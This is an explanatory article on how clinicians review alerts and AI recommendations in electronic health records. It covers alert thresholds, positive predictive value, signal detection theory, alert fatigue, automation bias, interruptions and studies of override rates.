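# Alert fatigue and divided attention in clinicians' review of AI recommendations

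## Alerts, explanations and human review in clinical software

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician warnings, predictions or advice about a particular patient. Some of it follows fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that react badly together, and some uses models that have learned patterns from the records of past patients. Most of it appears inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which doctors and nurses read and write a patient's record. Common alerts warn of drug interactions, allergies and dosing errors, or prompt the clinician towards recommended care (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*). In a survey from late 2024, about 66% of US physicians used some form of machine learning in practice (cited in Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026, *How Best to Explain Machine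 Learning Models to Clinicians*).

Clinical software that makes recommendations usually leaves the final decision to a clinician, who must accept, change or reject each one. Hospitals, vendors and regulators rely on this reviewer to catch the software's mistakes.

### From patient data to the screen

A recommendation passes through several steps, most of them automated, before a clinician sees it. *CDS Hooks*, a specification from the health data standards body HL7, describes one common route, in which the EHR requests advice from a separate program. HL7's companion guide, *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, gives the example of a patient taking warfarin, which slows blood clotting, whose doctor orders ketorolac, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Together the two drugs raise the risk of bleeding.

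A doctor can trigger a request to the advice program by opening a chart, selecting a drug or signing an order. The EHR then sends the program the identities of the user and the patient, the draft order, and the parts of the record the program needs, in this case the current medicines and diagnoses. The program has about half a second to answer. Its rule compares the new drug with the current medicines, finds the interaction, and checks for factors that make bleeding more or less likely, such as the patient's age, an earlier stomach bleed, or a medicine that protects the stomach.

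The answer comes back as one or more "cards", short blocks of text for the EHR to display. Each has a summary, a severity level (information, warning or critical) and usually some detail. It may also have a button that carries out the advice, in this case by replacing the ketorolac with acetaminophen. The guide's sample output for this single prescription has four cards. One states that the patient is *not* taking certain other drugs that would add to the danger, which is relevant but gives the clinician more to read.

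A learned model follows the same route with one extra step. Its output is a number, so somebody has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alert. Brown and colleagues used a model that takes 55 measurements, including vital signs and laboratory results, and estimates the chance that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. For their study, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of risk.

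A hospital's choice of alert threshold determines much of the reviewer's workload. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 ward patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate in the next day. One threshold might flag 16 of those 20, along with 64 patients who will be fine. Of these 80 alerts, 20% are correct, a share called the positive predictive value. A lower threshold might flag 19 of the 20, along with 171 who will be fine. It would identify three more patients in danger but produce 110 more alerts, halving the positive predictive value to 10%.

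Once a card is on the screen, HL7 allows for four outcomes. The clinician can accept a suggestion, ignore the card, dismiss it without comment, or dismiss it and give a reason. Both kinds of dismissal are overrides, meaning the clinician has closed the alert without following its advice, rightly or wrongly. The EHR can report acceptances and overrides to the advice program, with the time of each. It does not report ignored cards, partly because the clinician may still return to them, so the program's developers cannot count them from this feedback.

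Clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts are meant to help developers fix bad ones. In *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) give the example that if prescribers keep choosing "Benefits outweigh risks" in response to high-dose opioid warnings after surgery, the hospital may want to raise the alert's threshold for short-term surgical pain. The wording of the menus varies between systems ("Inaccurate allergy" in one, "Allergy is erroneous" in another), so the report sorts the reasons into six broad domains with 28 subdivisions. This cannot help much if the reason selected doesn't reflect why the clinician overrode the alert. Some of the junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed did not know how to answer alerts correctly, and one said that "you just choose something that makes sense".

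### How advice reaches the clinician

An interruptive alert, usually a box in the middle of the screen, stops the clinician's work until the clinician answers it. A passive alert is a flag or icon that the clinician can open or ignore. The same advice can take either form. HL7 suggests that a card with the "critical" level could appear as a blocking box, but the underlying standard lets the EHR maker design the screen. The same warning may therefore interrupt a doctor in one hospital and appear in a side panel in another, which makes studies of it hard to compare.

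Conventional systems check for drug interactions when the doctor signs the order, after the doctor has already decided what to prescribe. The HL7 guide recommends checking when the doctor first picks the drug instead, because it considers advice less of a burden during a decision than after it. The guide presents this as opinion and cites no measurement.

Interruptive and passive alerts both appear without a request, but clinicians can also ask software for advice. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, gives an example of each kind in its January 2026 guidance on decision support software. One program checks a patient's prescriptions for interactions and notifies the clinician. The other lists the known interactions between several drugs after a clinician types in their names. The pharmacology may be identical, but a clinician using the second program already has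 a question in mind and has chosen when to ask it. The weakness of requested advice is that a doctor who does not suspect a problem will not look it up.

Bedside monitor alarms, which sound when a patient's oxygen level falls or a sensor comes loose, are a separate subject from decision support alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) distinguishes the two because they come from different sources and call for different responses.

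### What the reviewer has to judge

A drug warning is the simplest thing to review because it is a specific claim about two named substances. An experienced prescriber often knows at once whether it matters for the patient.

A risk score is harder to review because it may not name a cause or a treatment. The reviewer has to work out what is wrong with the patient as well as whether to believe the score. When software outlines a suspicious area on a scan or proposes a category for it, the reviewer must judge that area while still searching the rest of the image.

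When software writes a draft, the clinician's task is to correct it. One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses a radiologist's findings to write a proposed summary for the report, including a diagnostic recommendation, which the clinician then revises and finalises. Drafted replies to patients' messages are reviewed in the same way. The reviewer has to read the whole draft, and the worst fault may be an omission. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can also comment on a clinician's own work. For example, a model can process a note that a doctor has just written and flag a test that the doctor has not ordered. The doctor then has to judge a criticism of a decision already made.

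A reviewer who takes the quickest way through each task will reject a warning's advice by closing the box but accept a finished draft's advice by sending it.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is anything that appears with a recommendation to show why the software made it. Rules and other simple models can supply their own, since the steps that produced the answer can be inspected. Many learned models are too complex for that. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes how developers apply a second method afterwards to approximate what such a model did. This approximation can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, even when the answer is correct for the patient.

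Brown and colleagues applied three explanation methods to their deterioration score. An attribution explanation gives each input a weight for its part in the prediction. For one patient, the largest weight shown in the example was for the concentration of oxygen that staff were delivering 25.8 hours after admission, which raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average input did. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. The same patient would have dropped below the 95th percentile with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less added oxygen and a higher blood pressure. A rule-based explanation states conditions that are enough for the prediction to hold. For this patient, they were lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply) above 1.4 at 20.4 hours, then delivered oxygen above 21%, more than 20 breaths a minute and a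 heart rate over 92 at 25.8 hours. If those conditions hold, changing the other inputs is unlikely to bring the patient below the 95th percentile.

All three describe the model, but none establishes what is making the patient ill. A counterfactual is especially easy to misread as a treatment plan. Turning down the oxygen would lower this patient's score but could seriously harm them.

For images, the usual explanation is a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced the result. A 2026 literature review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found overlays and similar attribution methods in 37 of its studies, or 72.5%. Hildt describes a research team that trained three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans, each of which classified more than 82% of the test scans correctly. When the team used the same explanation method on all three,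 the highlighted brain regions overlapped only in part. Each overlay would show a doctor the regions that influenced that network's result, which may not be the regions that matter in Alzheimer's disease.

Two further kinds of explanation are closer to the way clinicians explain things to each other. One is comparison with similar patients. In an FDA example, software for chronic lung disease compares a patient's daily step count with those of people of similar age and disease severity, and notes how many days of data are missing. The other is a written reason, such as the warfarin card's statement, in ordinary medical prose, that anti-inflammatory painkillers interfere with the platelets that help blood to clot. A pharmacist wrote that sentence or could have checked it in advance, but when a language model writes a new reason for each patient, nobody has checked it before the reviewer reads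 it.

### Ignored warnings and accepted mistakes

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts, attributed to the alerts being too numerous, repetitive or irrelevant. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that most alerts are clinically inconsequential, and that clinicians who rightly ignore those go on to ignore critical ones too. The term is loosely defined, and researchers disagree about whether overload or repetition causes the fatigue. Newton and colleagues point out that most studies infer fatigue from overrides and response times without asking clinicians what they were thinking. Some of their interviewees closed an alert within moments and still found it a useful prompt.

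Automation bias is the opposite error, in which the reviewer follows an automated recommendation although the available evidence shows it to be wrong. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, aviation researchers described it first, and medical researchers later documented it in decision support. The FDA also includes cases in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that clinicians may take the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. But an alert can be absent for an ordinary reason, such as a privacy restriction. In an example from HL7's drug-interaction guide, a patient has allowed only a mental health prescriber to see that they take an antidepressant. A program that respects this choice cannot warn another doctor about an interaction with that drug.

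Both errors have turned up in studies of clinical work. In Copenhagen, researchers ran a model that analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest. It was faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer cases. Yet Hildt reports that in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. Nobody has established why, but Hildt suspects that the lack of any explanation for the alerts and the model's many false alarms played a part. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the opposite error in a mammography experiment, in which radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell steeply, even among the most experienced.

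Attention fragmentation occurs when interruptions and switches between tasks, patients or screens break a clinician's work into short pieces. Studies that use software logs usually measure it by counting attention switches, which are recorded moves from one task or patient chart to another. A doctor who leaves one chart to answer a question about a second patient and then returns has made two switches. Fragmentation can contribute both to wrongly dismissing alerts and to wrongly accepting recommendations. A doctor in Newton and colleagues' study was "much more likely to dismiss" an alert of doubtful importance when other priorities competed with it. *MDEF-AI* describes the reverse effect, in which mental load uses up people's capacity for criticism and makes them more inclined to go along with the software.

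A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If it relies on a clinician to catch errors, it needs separate figures for how often reviewers act on correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because neither figure can be inferred from the other. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and 90 are correct. A reviewer who accepts everything lets all ten mistakes through, while one who dismisses everything stops the mistakes but also loses the 90 correct recommendations. A reviewer who dismisses ten at random will, on average, stop one mistake and lose nine correct recommendations, even though that reviewer's override rate matches the software's error rate.

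American law already depends on this kind of review. Decision support software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from this exemption because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. In its examples of software that qualifies, it expects the clinician to have enough time. But even a non-urgent drug warning can reach a doctor who has three other charts open and a dozen more warnings to clear.

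## Theory: why more alerts can mean fewer useful responses

How many of those dozen warnings deserve the doctor's attention depends partly on the software's accuracy and partly on how common the danger is. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to people on watch since the early 1960s, gives a way to work this out. It applies both to the program that raises the alert and to the clinician who reviews it.

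### Thresholds and false alerts

The theory divides cases into signals (say, patients who will deteriorate) and noise (patients who will not). Each case produces some amount of evidence, such as a risk score. Signals tend to score higher than noise, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Sensitivity is the share of signals that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of noise cases that score below it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

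Neither figure tells a clinician how far to trust an alert. For that the clinician needs the positive predictive value, which also depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who are in danger:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The proportion of alerts that are true is the share of patients with a true alert divided by the share with any alert, true or false. At a prevalence of 2%, there are 49 safe patients for every one in danger, so false alerts can outnumber true ones even when the system detects most patients in danger and rarely flags safe ones. Computer security teams have the same problem in a more extreme form. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts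 related to real attacks.

Take a ward of 1,000 patients again, 20 of whom will deteriorate, and compare two possible settings for an alert.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| True alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 38% |
| Share of alerts clinicians act on (assumed) | 30% | 70% |
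| Patients in danger who get a response | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Needless responses | about 29 | about 14 |

The less sensitive setting, with the higher alert threshold, reaches more of the patients in danger and wastes less of the clinicians' time. But this result depends on the response rates, which are assumptions chosen for illustration. The lower threshold produces 16 true alerts and the higher one produces 12, so the lower threshold loses its advantage if its response rate is more than a quarter below the rate at the higher threshold. For example, if clinicians act on 70% of alerts at the higher threshold, the break-even rate at the lower one is 52.5%, because 70% of 12 and 52.5% of 16 are both 8.4.

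The example also assumes that clinicians act on true and false alerts equally often. Suppose that at the lower threshold they act on 60% of the true alerts and 25% of the false ones. Their overall response rate is still 30%, but they now reach 9.6 patients in danger, more than at the higher threshold. A low response rate alone therefore does not show that a hospital has too many alerts.

Even if clinicians never tired of alerts, the best alert threshold would depend on how they respond and how much work they have time for. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of requesting a service unprompted and a 60% chance if an algorithm flags them. The algorithm ranks everyone perfectly by need. Flagging the top 40 produces 30 requests on average. If the service can handle 40 requests, ten places go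 unused, so it should flag 60 people. If it can handle only ten, it should flag 30, because places go to requesters at random and flagging more people would let those with less need take places from those with more.

The same mathematics applies to clinical alerts, with the clinician's decision to treat replacing the request. Chan and colleagues ran a simulation using data from a sepsis warning system in eight New York hospitals. With commonly used thresholds, up to 40% fewer true cases received care than with the best threshold. In their model, a flagged patient's chance of a response does not depend on how many others the software flags, so the results leave out fatigue, which would be a further drawback of flagging more people.

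### Overload and desensitization

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes the two main explanations for why a response rate might fall from 70% to 30%, cognitive overload and desensitization. In overload, clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort, and uninformative alerts use up some of that capacity. In desensitization, an alert works best when clinicians first notice it and becomes less effective with repeated exposure.

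If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts, and more when the load lightens. How long an alert has been in use shouldn't matter much. If desensitization is the cause, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then decline month by month, even if the workload is steady and the alert is always correct.

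Overload and desensitization also call for different remedies. A hospital can reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts or simplifying the work around them. It can counter desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing their appearance so that they seem new, but a redesign will not help much if the clinician's main problem is the number of alerts. Both mechanisms could operate at once, although when Ancker and colleagues tested them on primary care records, the results partly supported overload and did not support desensitization.

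Later writers often conflate the two hypotheses. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describe alert fatigue as progressive desensitization caused by excessive, non-specific or badly timed warnings. This definition combines the mechanism of one hypothesis with the causes proposed by the other, which would make either hard to test.

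People also learn, consciously or not, when an alarm is unreliable. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use probability matching, which means responding to a signal about as often as responding proves useful. If clinicians on the imaginary ward matched exactly, they would act on 14% of alerts at the lower threshold and 38% at the higher one, reaching about 2.2 and 4.6 of the patients in danger. The higher threshold would again reach more of them, this time without an arbitrary choice of response rates. Real clinicians presumably do better than this because they look at the patient as well as the alert. But a clinician who gives less attention to an unreliable alert may have learned how often it is right, rather than become fatigued.

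### The reviewer's own threshold

A person who checks software is a detector too, and the signals are the software's mistakes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) both view human oversight this way. The latter adds that a reviewer must first be able to notice the relevant cues. A poorly designed screen, too little time or a lapse of attention can prevent that.

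Two numbers describe the reviewer. One, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the person tells wrong advice from right. The other, the criterion c, measures how much evidence the person needs before objecting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and F is the share of correct statements the reviewer wrongly changes. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations.

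Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of the software's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct advice, while another catches 27% and wrongly rejects 0.6%. Both are equally good at telling right advice from wrong (each has a d′ of about 1.9), although the second may look careless. The second reviewer needs more convincing before objecting (a c of about 1.6, against 0.7). Better information might raise d′ for either. If the second reviewer were told to be more suspicious, they would catch more errors but also reject more good advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that similar overall results can hide differences like these, and reports that expertise does not protect people from a bias induced by a system's design.

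### Long watches and rare targets

Much of the psychology of missed signals began with wartime radar. Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by about 10% within half an hour and kept falling slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to concentrate had no effect.

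Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people on watch become more reluctant to report a signal, while their ability to distinguish signals stays the same. In the same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor found that this ability fell. Some researchers later proposed that both could be right, with reluctance the main change when events are infrequent and the ability to distinguish signals falling as events become more frequent. A third possibility is that the watcher spends part of the session looking elsewhere or daydreaming. Real detections and false reports would then fall together, and the data would look much like greater reluctance to report combined with a weaker ability to distinguish signals (a lower d′). *Beyond detection rate* points out that a detection rate alone cannot settle the matter, because it reflects both attention and willingness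 to respond.

The vigilance decrement probably applies more to a radiologist working through a long list of scans than to a doctor answering a pop-up. Even for scans, it is an imperfect fit. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the classic experiments used signals that soon vanished, while a screening image stays on screen until the reader moves on.

People miss rare targets even when the targets stay in view. In laboratory searches, making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where 1–30% of trials had a target with searches where about half did. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target (a standardised difference of 1.80, which is very large for psychology), but had no reliable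 effect on d′, a measure of how well they can tell whether a target is present. Professional searchers showed no reliable advantage over novices.

The true effect may be smaller. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can mean that weak results went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they were right. Each "correct, nothing there" reinforces the expectation of finding nothing. Workers outside the laboratory seldom get such prompt feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may overstate the problem.

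Still, the effect has appeared in more realistic settings. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested mammogram readers on the same cancers in the clinic and in an experiment. In the clinic, the cases were presented as part of the readers' ordinary work, where about 1% of cases had cancer. In the experiment, the readers knew they were being tested, and half the cases had cancer. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the experiment, according to the news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since readers would if anything have tried harder with patients they believed were real.

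People miss even more targets when the targets are extremely rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mind wandering may explain some of these misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that it was the main reason people missed the less common targets.

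Rarity could make clinicians miss real emergencies as well as software mistakes. When only 14% of alerts are correct, real emergencies are rare and the clinician gets used to dismissing alerts. A clinician whose program makes correct recommendations 95% of the time rarely sees a mistake and gets used to accepting them. Alert fatigue and automation bias could therefore have a common cause. This is an extrapolation, because most of these experiments involved searching pictures rather than judging advice. If it holds, improving the software would make each remaining mistake harder for the reviewer to catch.

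### Picking up an interrupted task

An interruptive alert can also damage the work it interrupts. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, proposed that the most active goal in a person's memory directs what they do next. When someone sets a goal aside, its activation fades and newer goals compete with it. To recover it, the person needs a cue, such as a half-completed field on the screen. They must have linked the cue to the goal before turning away, and the cue must still be there when they return. They can make that link during the "interruption lag", the moment between noticing that an interruption is coming and dealing with it. Altmann and Trafton tested the basic memory model on a disc-moving puzzle, but how it applies to interruptions was a prediction.

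Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) tested part of that prediction in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*. Twelve students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the computer interrupted them by making them follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. Their first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds on average, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when they weren't interrupted. Longer interruptions caused longer delays, but in a second experiment, with interruptions of up to 58 seconds, the delay began to level off once interruptions lasted somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. Students also resumed at the wrong step in 2% of cases after a three-second interruption and in 10% after interruptions of 38 seconds or more.

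Later studies support some of the theory. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, interruptions caused people to do steps out of order but not to make more errors of other kinds, which suggests they had lost their place and were not just distracted. Longer interruptions were only slightly more disruptive, and that difference could have been chance. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* found that people with more working memory resumed more accurately but no faster, whereas the theory predicts they would also be faster.

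A delay of 0.6 seconds is trivial for a doctor, even many times a day, but resuming at the wrong step could be serious if the doctor is adjusting a patient's doses and skips one. An alert box that appears the instant the doctor clicks "sign" leaves no interruption lag and may cover the part of the screen that would have served as a cue, whereas a passive alert lets the doctor finish the step first. None of these experiments used clinicians or medical records, so they suggest what to look for in a hospital but do not show how often it happens. Interruptions can also help, as with the telephone call to Mackworth's watchers, which broke up a monotonous task that had no sequence of steps in which to lose their place.

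### When review adds errors

A reviewer can remove the software's errors and can also introduce new ones. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and o the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects. (This d is a simple proportion, unlike d′.) Then:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o

Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct advice. Of every 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and the reviewer misses 20 of them. The other 950 are right and the reviewer rejects 47.5 of those. The final error rate is 6.75%, which is worse than the software's 5% without review.

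The formula assumes that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right decision, and that rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong one. In practice, a doctor may reject a good suggestion and choose something equally good, so the formula can make review look worse than it is. A doctor may also replace a bad suggestion with another bad one, so the formula can make review look better than it is. It also treats all errors as equally harmful.

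Under those assumptions, review helps only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × o. With the numbers above, the reviewer would have to wrongly reject less than about 3.2% of correct advice or catch more than 95% of the errors. The same reviewer would also help if the software were wrong more than about 7.7% of the time.

The reviewer could also do better by objecting less. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best criterion, which multiplies the odds that a statement is true by the relative stakes of the two mistakes. At a 5% error rate the odds are 19 to 1, so if both mistakes matter equally, the reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely with wrong advice as with right advice. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 would then catch about 27% of errors and wrongly reject 0.6% of correct advice, as the apparently careless reviewer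 described earlier did. The final error rate falls to about 4.2%.

In medicine, missing an error and wrongly rejecting a recommendation rarely do equal harm. Suppose a wrong rejection does one unit of harm and a missed error does ten. Without review, 1,000 recommendations would do 500 units of harm. The reviewer who catches 60% of errors would cut that to about 248, despite raising the total number of errors, while the more reluctant reviewer would cut it only to about 370. So a hospital cannot decide from error rates alone whether review is worthwhile or how sceptical its reviewers should be.

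It also cannot assume that d and o will stay the same when the software changes. If the program's error rate fell from 5% to 1% and the first reviewer behaved as before, the final error rate would be 5.35%, more than five times the software's own. The research on rare targets suggests that the reviewer would adapt by objecting less often. The reviewer would then wrongly reject fewer recommendations, but would also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

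## Alert logs: how often clinicians override, and what an override means

EHRs store each alert with the clinician's response, so a hospital can count hundreds of thousands of overrides without recruiting volunteers. The logs do not record whether the alert was right. An expert has to review the patient's chart to judge that, which takes far longer than counting overrides.

### What a log records

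A typical log entry records the time, the patient, the clinician, the rule behind the alert, the button clicked and any override reason. Researchers divide the number of overrides by the number of alerts. Dividing by the number of orders instead can give a much lower rate. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing, summarised in HealthExec's news item *Study*, Karen Nanji and colleagues found 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. Clinicians overrode 82,889 alerts, which is 53% of the alerts but only 4% of the orders.

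A rate calculated over all alerts also gives the most weight to the clinicians who receive the most alerts. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) found in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* that 5% of clinicians at Duke University's health system saw 41% of the alerts.

Researchers also differ in how they define a response. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the group of orders it proposed, whether or not they then placed an order. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, a 2026 review by Ray, Wilson and colleagues, defines overrides broadly to include not responding at all, or clicking "acknowledge" and then doing nothing.

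Passive alerts are even harder to interpret, because a clinician may never have to answer them. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019) tracked what primary care doctors did after opening 616 such alerts. They went straight to the patient's record after 55% of the alerts that recommended a medicine, 47% of those that recommended a test and 28% of those that only gave information. When they didn't, the alert stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds, long enough to read a short message, but a study that counted only further action would class these alerts as ignored.

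### How often clinicians override

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts. The pooled average override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is a poor guide to the rate at any particular hospital. Only five of the 44 studies examined patient outcomes.

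Results also vary across studies of other alerts. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, published in July 2026, covered 96 kinds of alert. Most kinds concerned the use of medicines, but most of the alerts that fired were about preventive care. Clinicians saw six or seven alerts per visit and acted on 14.65% of them. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* counted 102,887 medication alerts in an emergency department and found that doctors overrode 64% of them.

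In the emergency study, senior doctors overrode alerts less often than doctors in training (56% against 64%), and doctors as a whole overrode a smaller share of alerts for the sickest patients (57%) than for the least sick (69%). If workload were the main cause of overrides, one might expect more of them for the sickest patients, who presumably demand the most from their doctors. But drug warnings may also be more relevant to very sick patients, and the log cannot separate the effect of relevance from that of workload.

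There is no agreed standard for a good acceptance rate. David Bates, a researcher in medication safety, told EHRIntelligence that an alert with less than a one in three chance of changing what the clinician does is probably not worth the interruption. The average drug-interaction alert doesn't meet that standard. But one person who builds alerts, interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), thought 20% acceptance was very good.

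### Whether the override was right

To judge whether overrides were appropriate, researchers usually draw a sample, agree on criteria for each type of alert and have clinicians read the charts. The results depend heavily on the criteria. If a doctor prescribes two interacting drugs and orders a blood test to watch for trouble, one panel might accept the override, while a stricter panel might want a different drug. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. Differences that large probably reflect the alerts and the criteria at least as much as the doctors.

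*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) is a good example of the method. It covered 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant warnings had already been screened out. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers then assessed eight randomly chosen overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, 496 in all, and judged 68.2% appropriate. Most of the other overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage, or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin. The sample may not represent ordinary prescribers, but it is hard to tell in which direction it errs, because a clinician who overrides nearly everything may be careless or may receive worse alerts.

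The type of alert makes a large difference. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied warnings about drugs that can harm patients with weak kidneys. Clinicians overrode 78.2% of these warnings, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate.

In a second study, published in 2018, Nanji's team found the same contrast inside one 793-bed teaching hospital. Over three years, clinicians there overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers considered about 60% of the overrides they examined appropriate, and the rate varied widely by alert type. They approved 98% of duplicate-drug overrides and 96.5% of allergy overrides, but only 2.2% of kidney-alert overrides. Livernois's news report, *75% of medication alert overrides pose harm to patients*, gives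 these figures, which contradict its headline.

A hospital that looked only at override rates could miss the difference between useless alerts and correct alerts that clinicians wrongly dismissed. In Nanji's earlier outpatient study, clinicians overrode 78.0% of kidney alerts and 77.4% of allergy alerts. If those overrides resembled the later hospital ones, the kidney alerts were mostly right and the allergy alerts were mostly useless, even though their override rates were nearly the same.

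Some hospitals have a second reviewer, whose decisions offer another way to judge overrides. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) counted 38,409 alerts that the software graded "very severe" in a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists checked some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of those. Half of all the alerts concerned one combination of two kinds of blood thinner, and many false alerts arose because the software searched for interacting drugs over too long a period or did not consider the patient's ECG. A pharmacist's decision not to recommend a change is weaker evidence than a chart review, since the pharmacist may be hurried too. Still, the 3.2% figure makes it hard to believe that most of the "very severe" alerts described a serious mistake.

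Inappropriate overrides can still be harmful. An intensive care study cited in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) linked them to a sixfold increase in the risk of injury from medication.

### Bad alerts or automatic clicks

Masud and colleagues examined every drug-allergy alert that prescribers received in 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 alerts, which involved 9,111 patients. This high override rate alone is not proof that the prescribers were exhausted.

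Another possible explanation is that many overrides were justified. The doctor had ordered the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy in only 9.7% of cases. The rest concerned a different drug in the same class or a loosely related group. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Many recorded reactions were also not allergies in the strict sense, with nausea and vomiting both among the five most common. A doctor who sees that a patient took the same painkiller last month without trouble has a good reason to override the alert.

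Masud and colleagues conclude that software could perhaps suppress 52% to 70% of these alerts. They assume that patients who received a drug tolerated it, but they did not check for reactions afterwards. A few drugs can also cause a reaction in someone who has taken them safely before.

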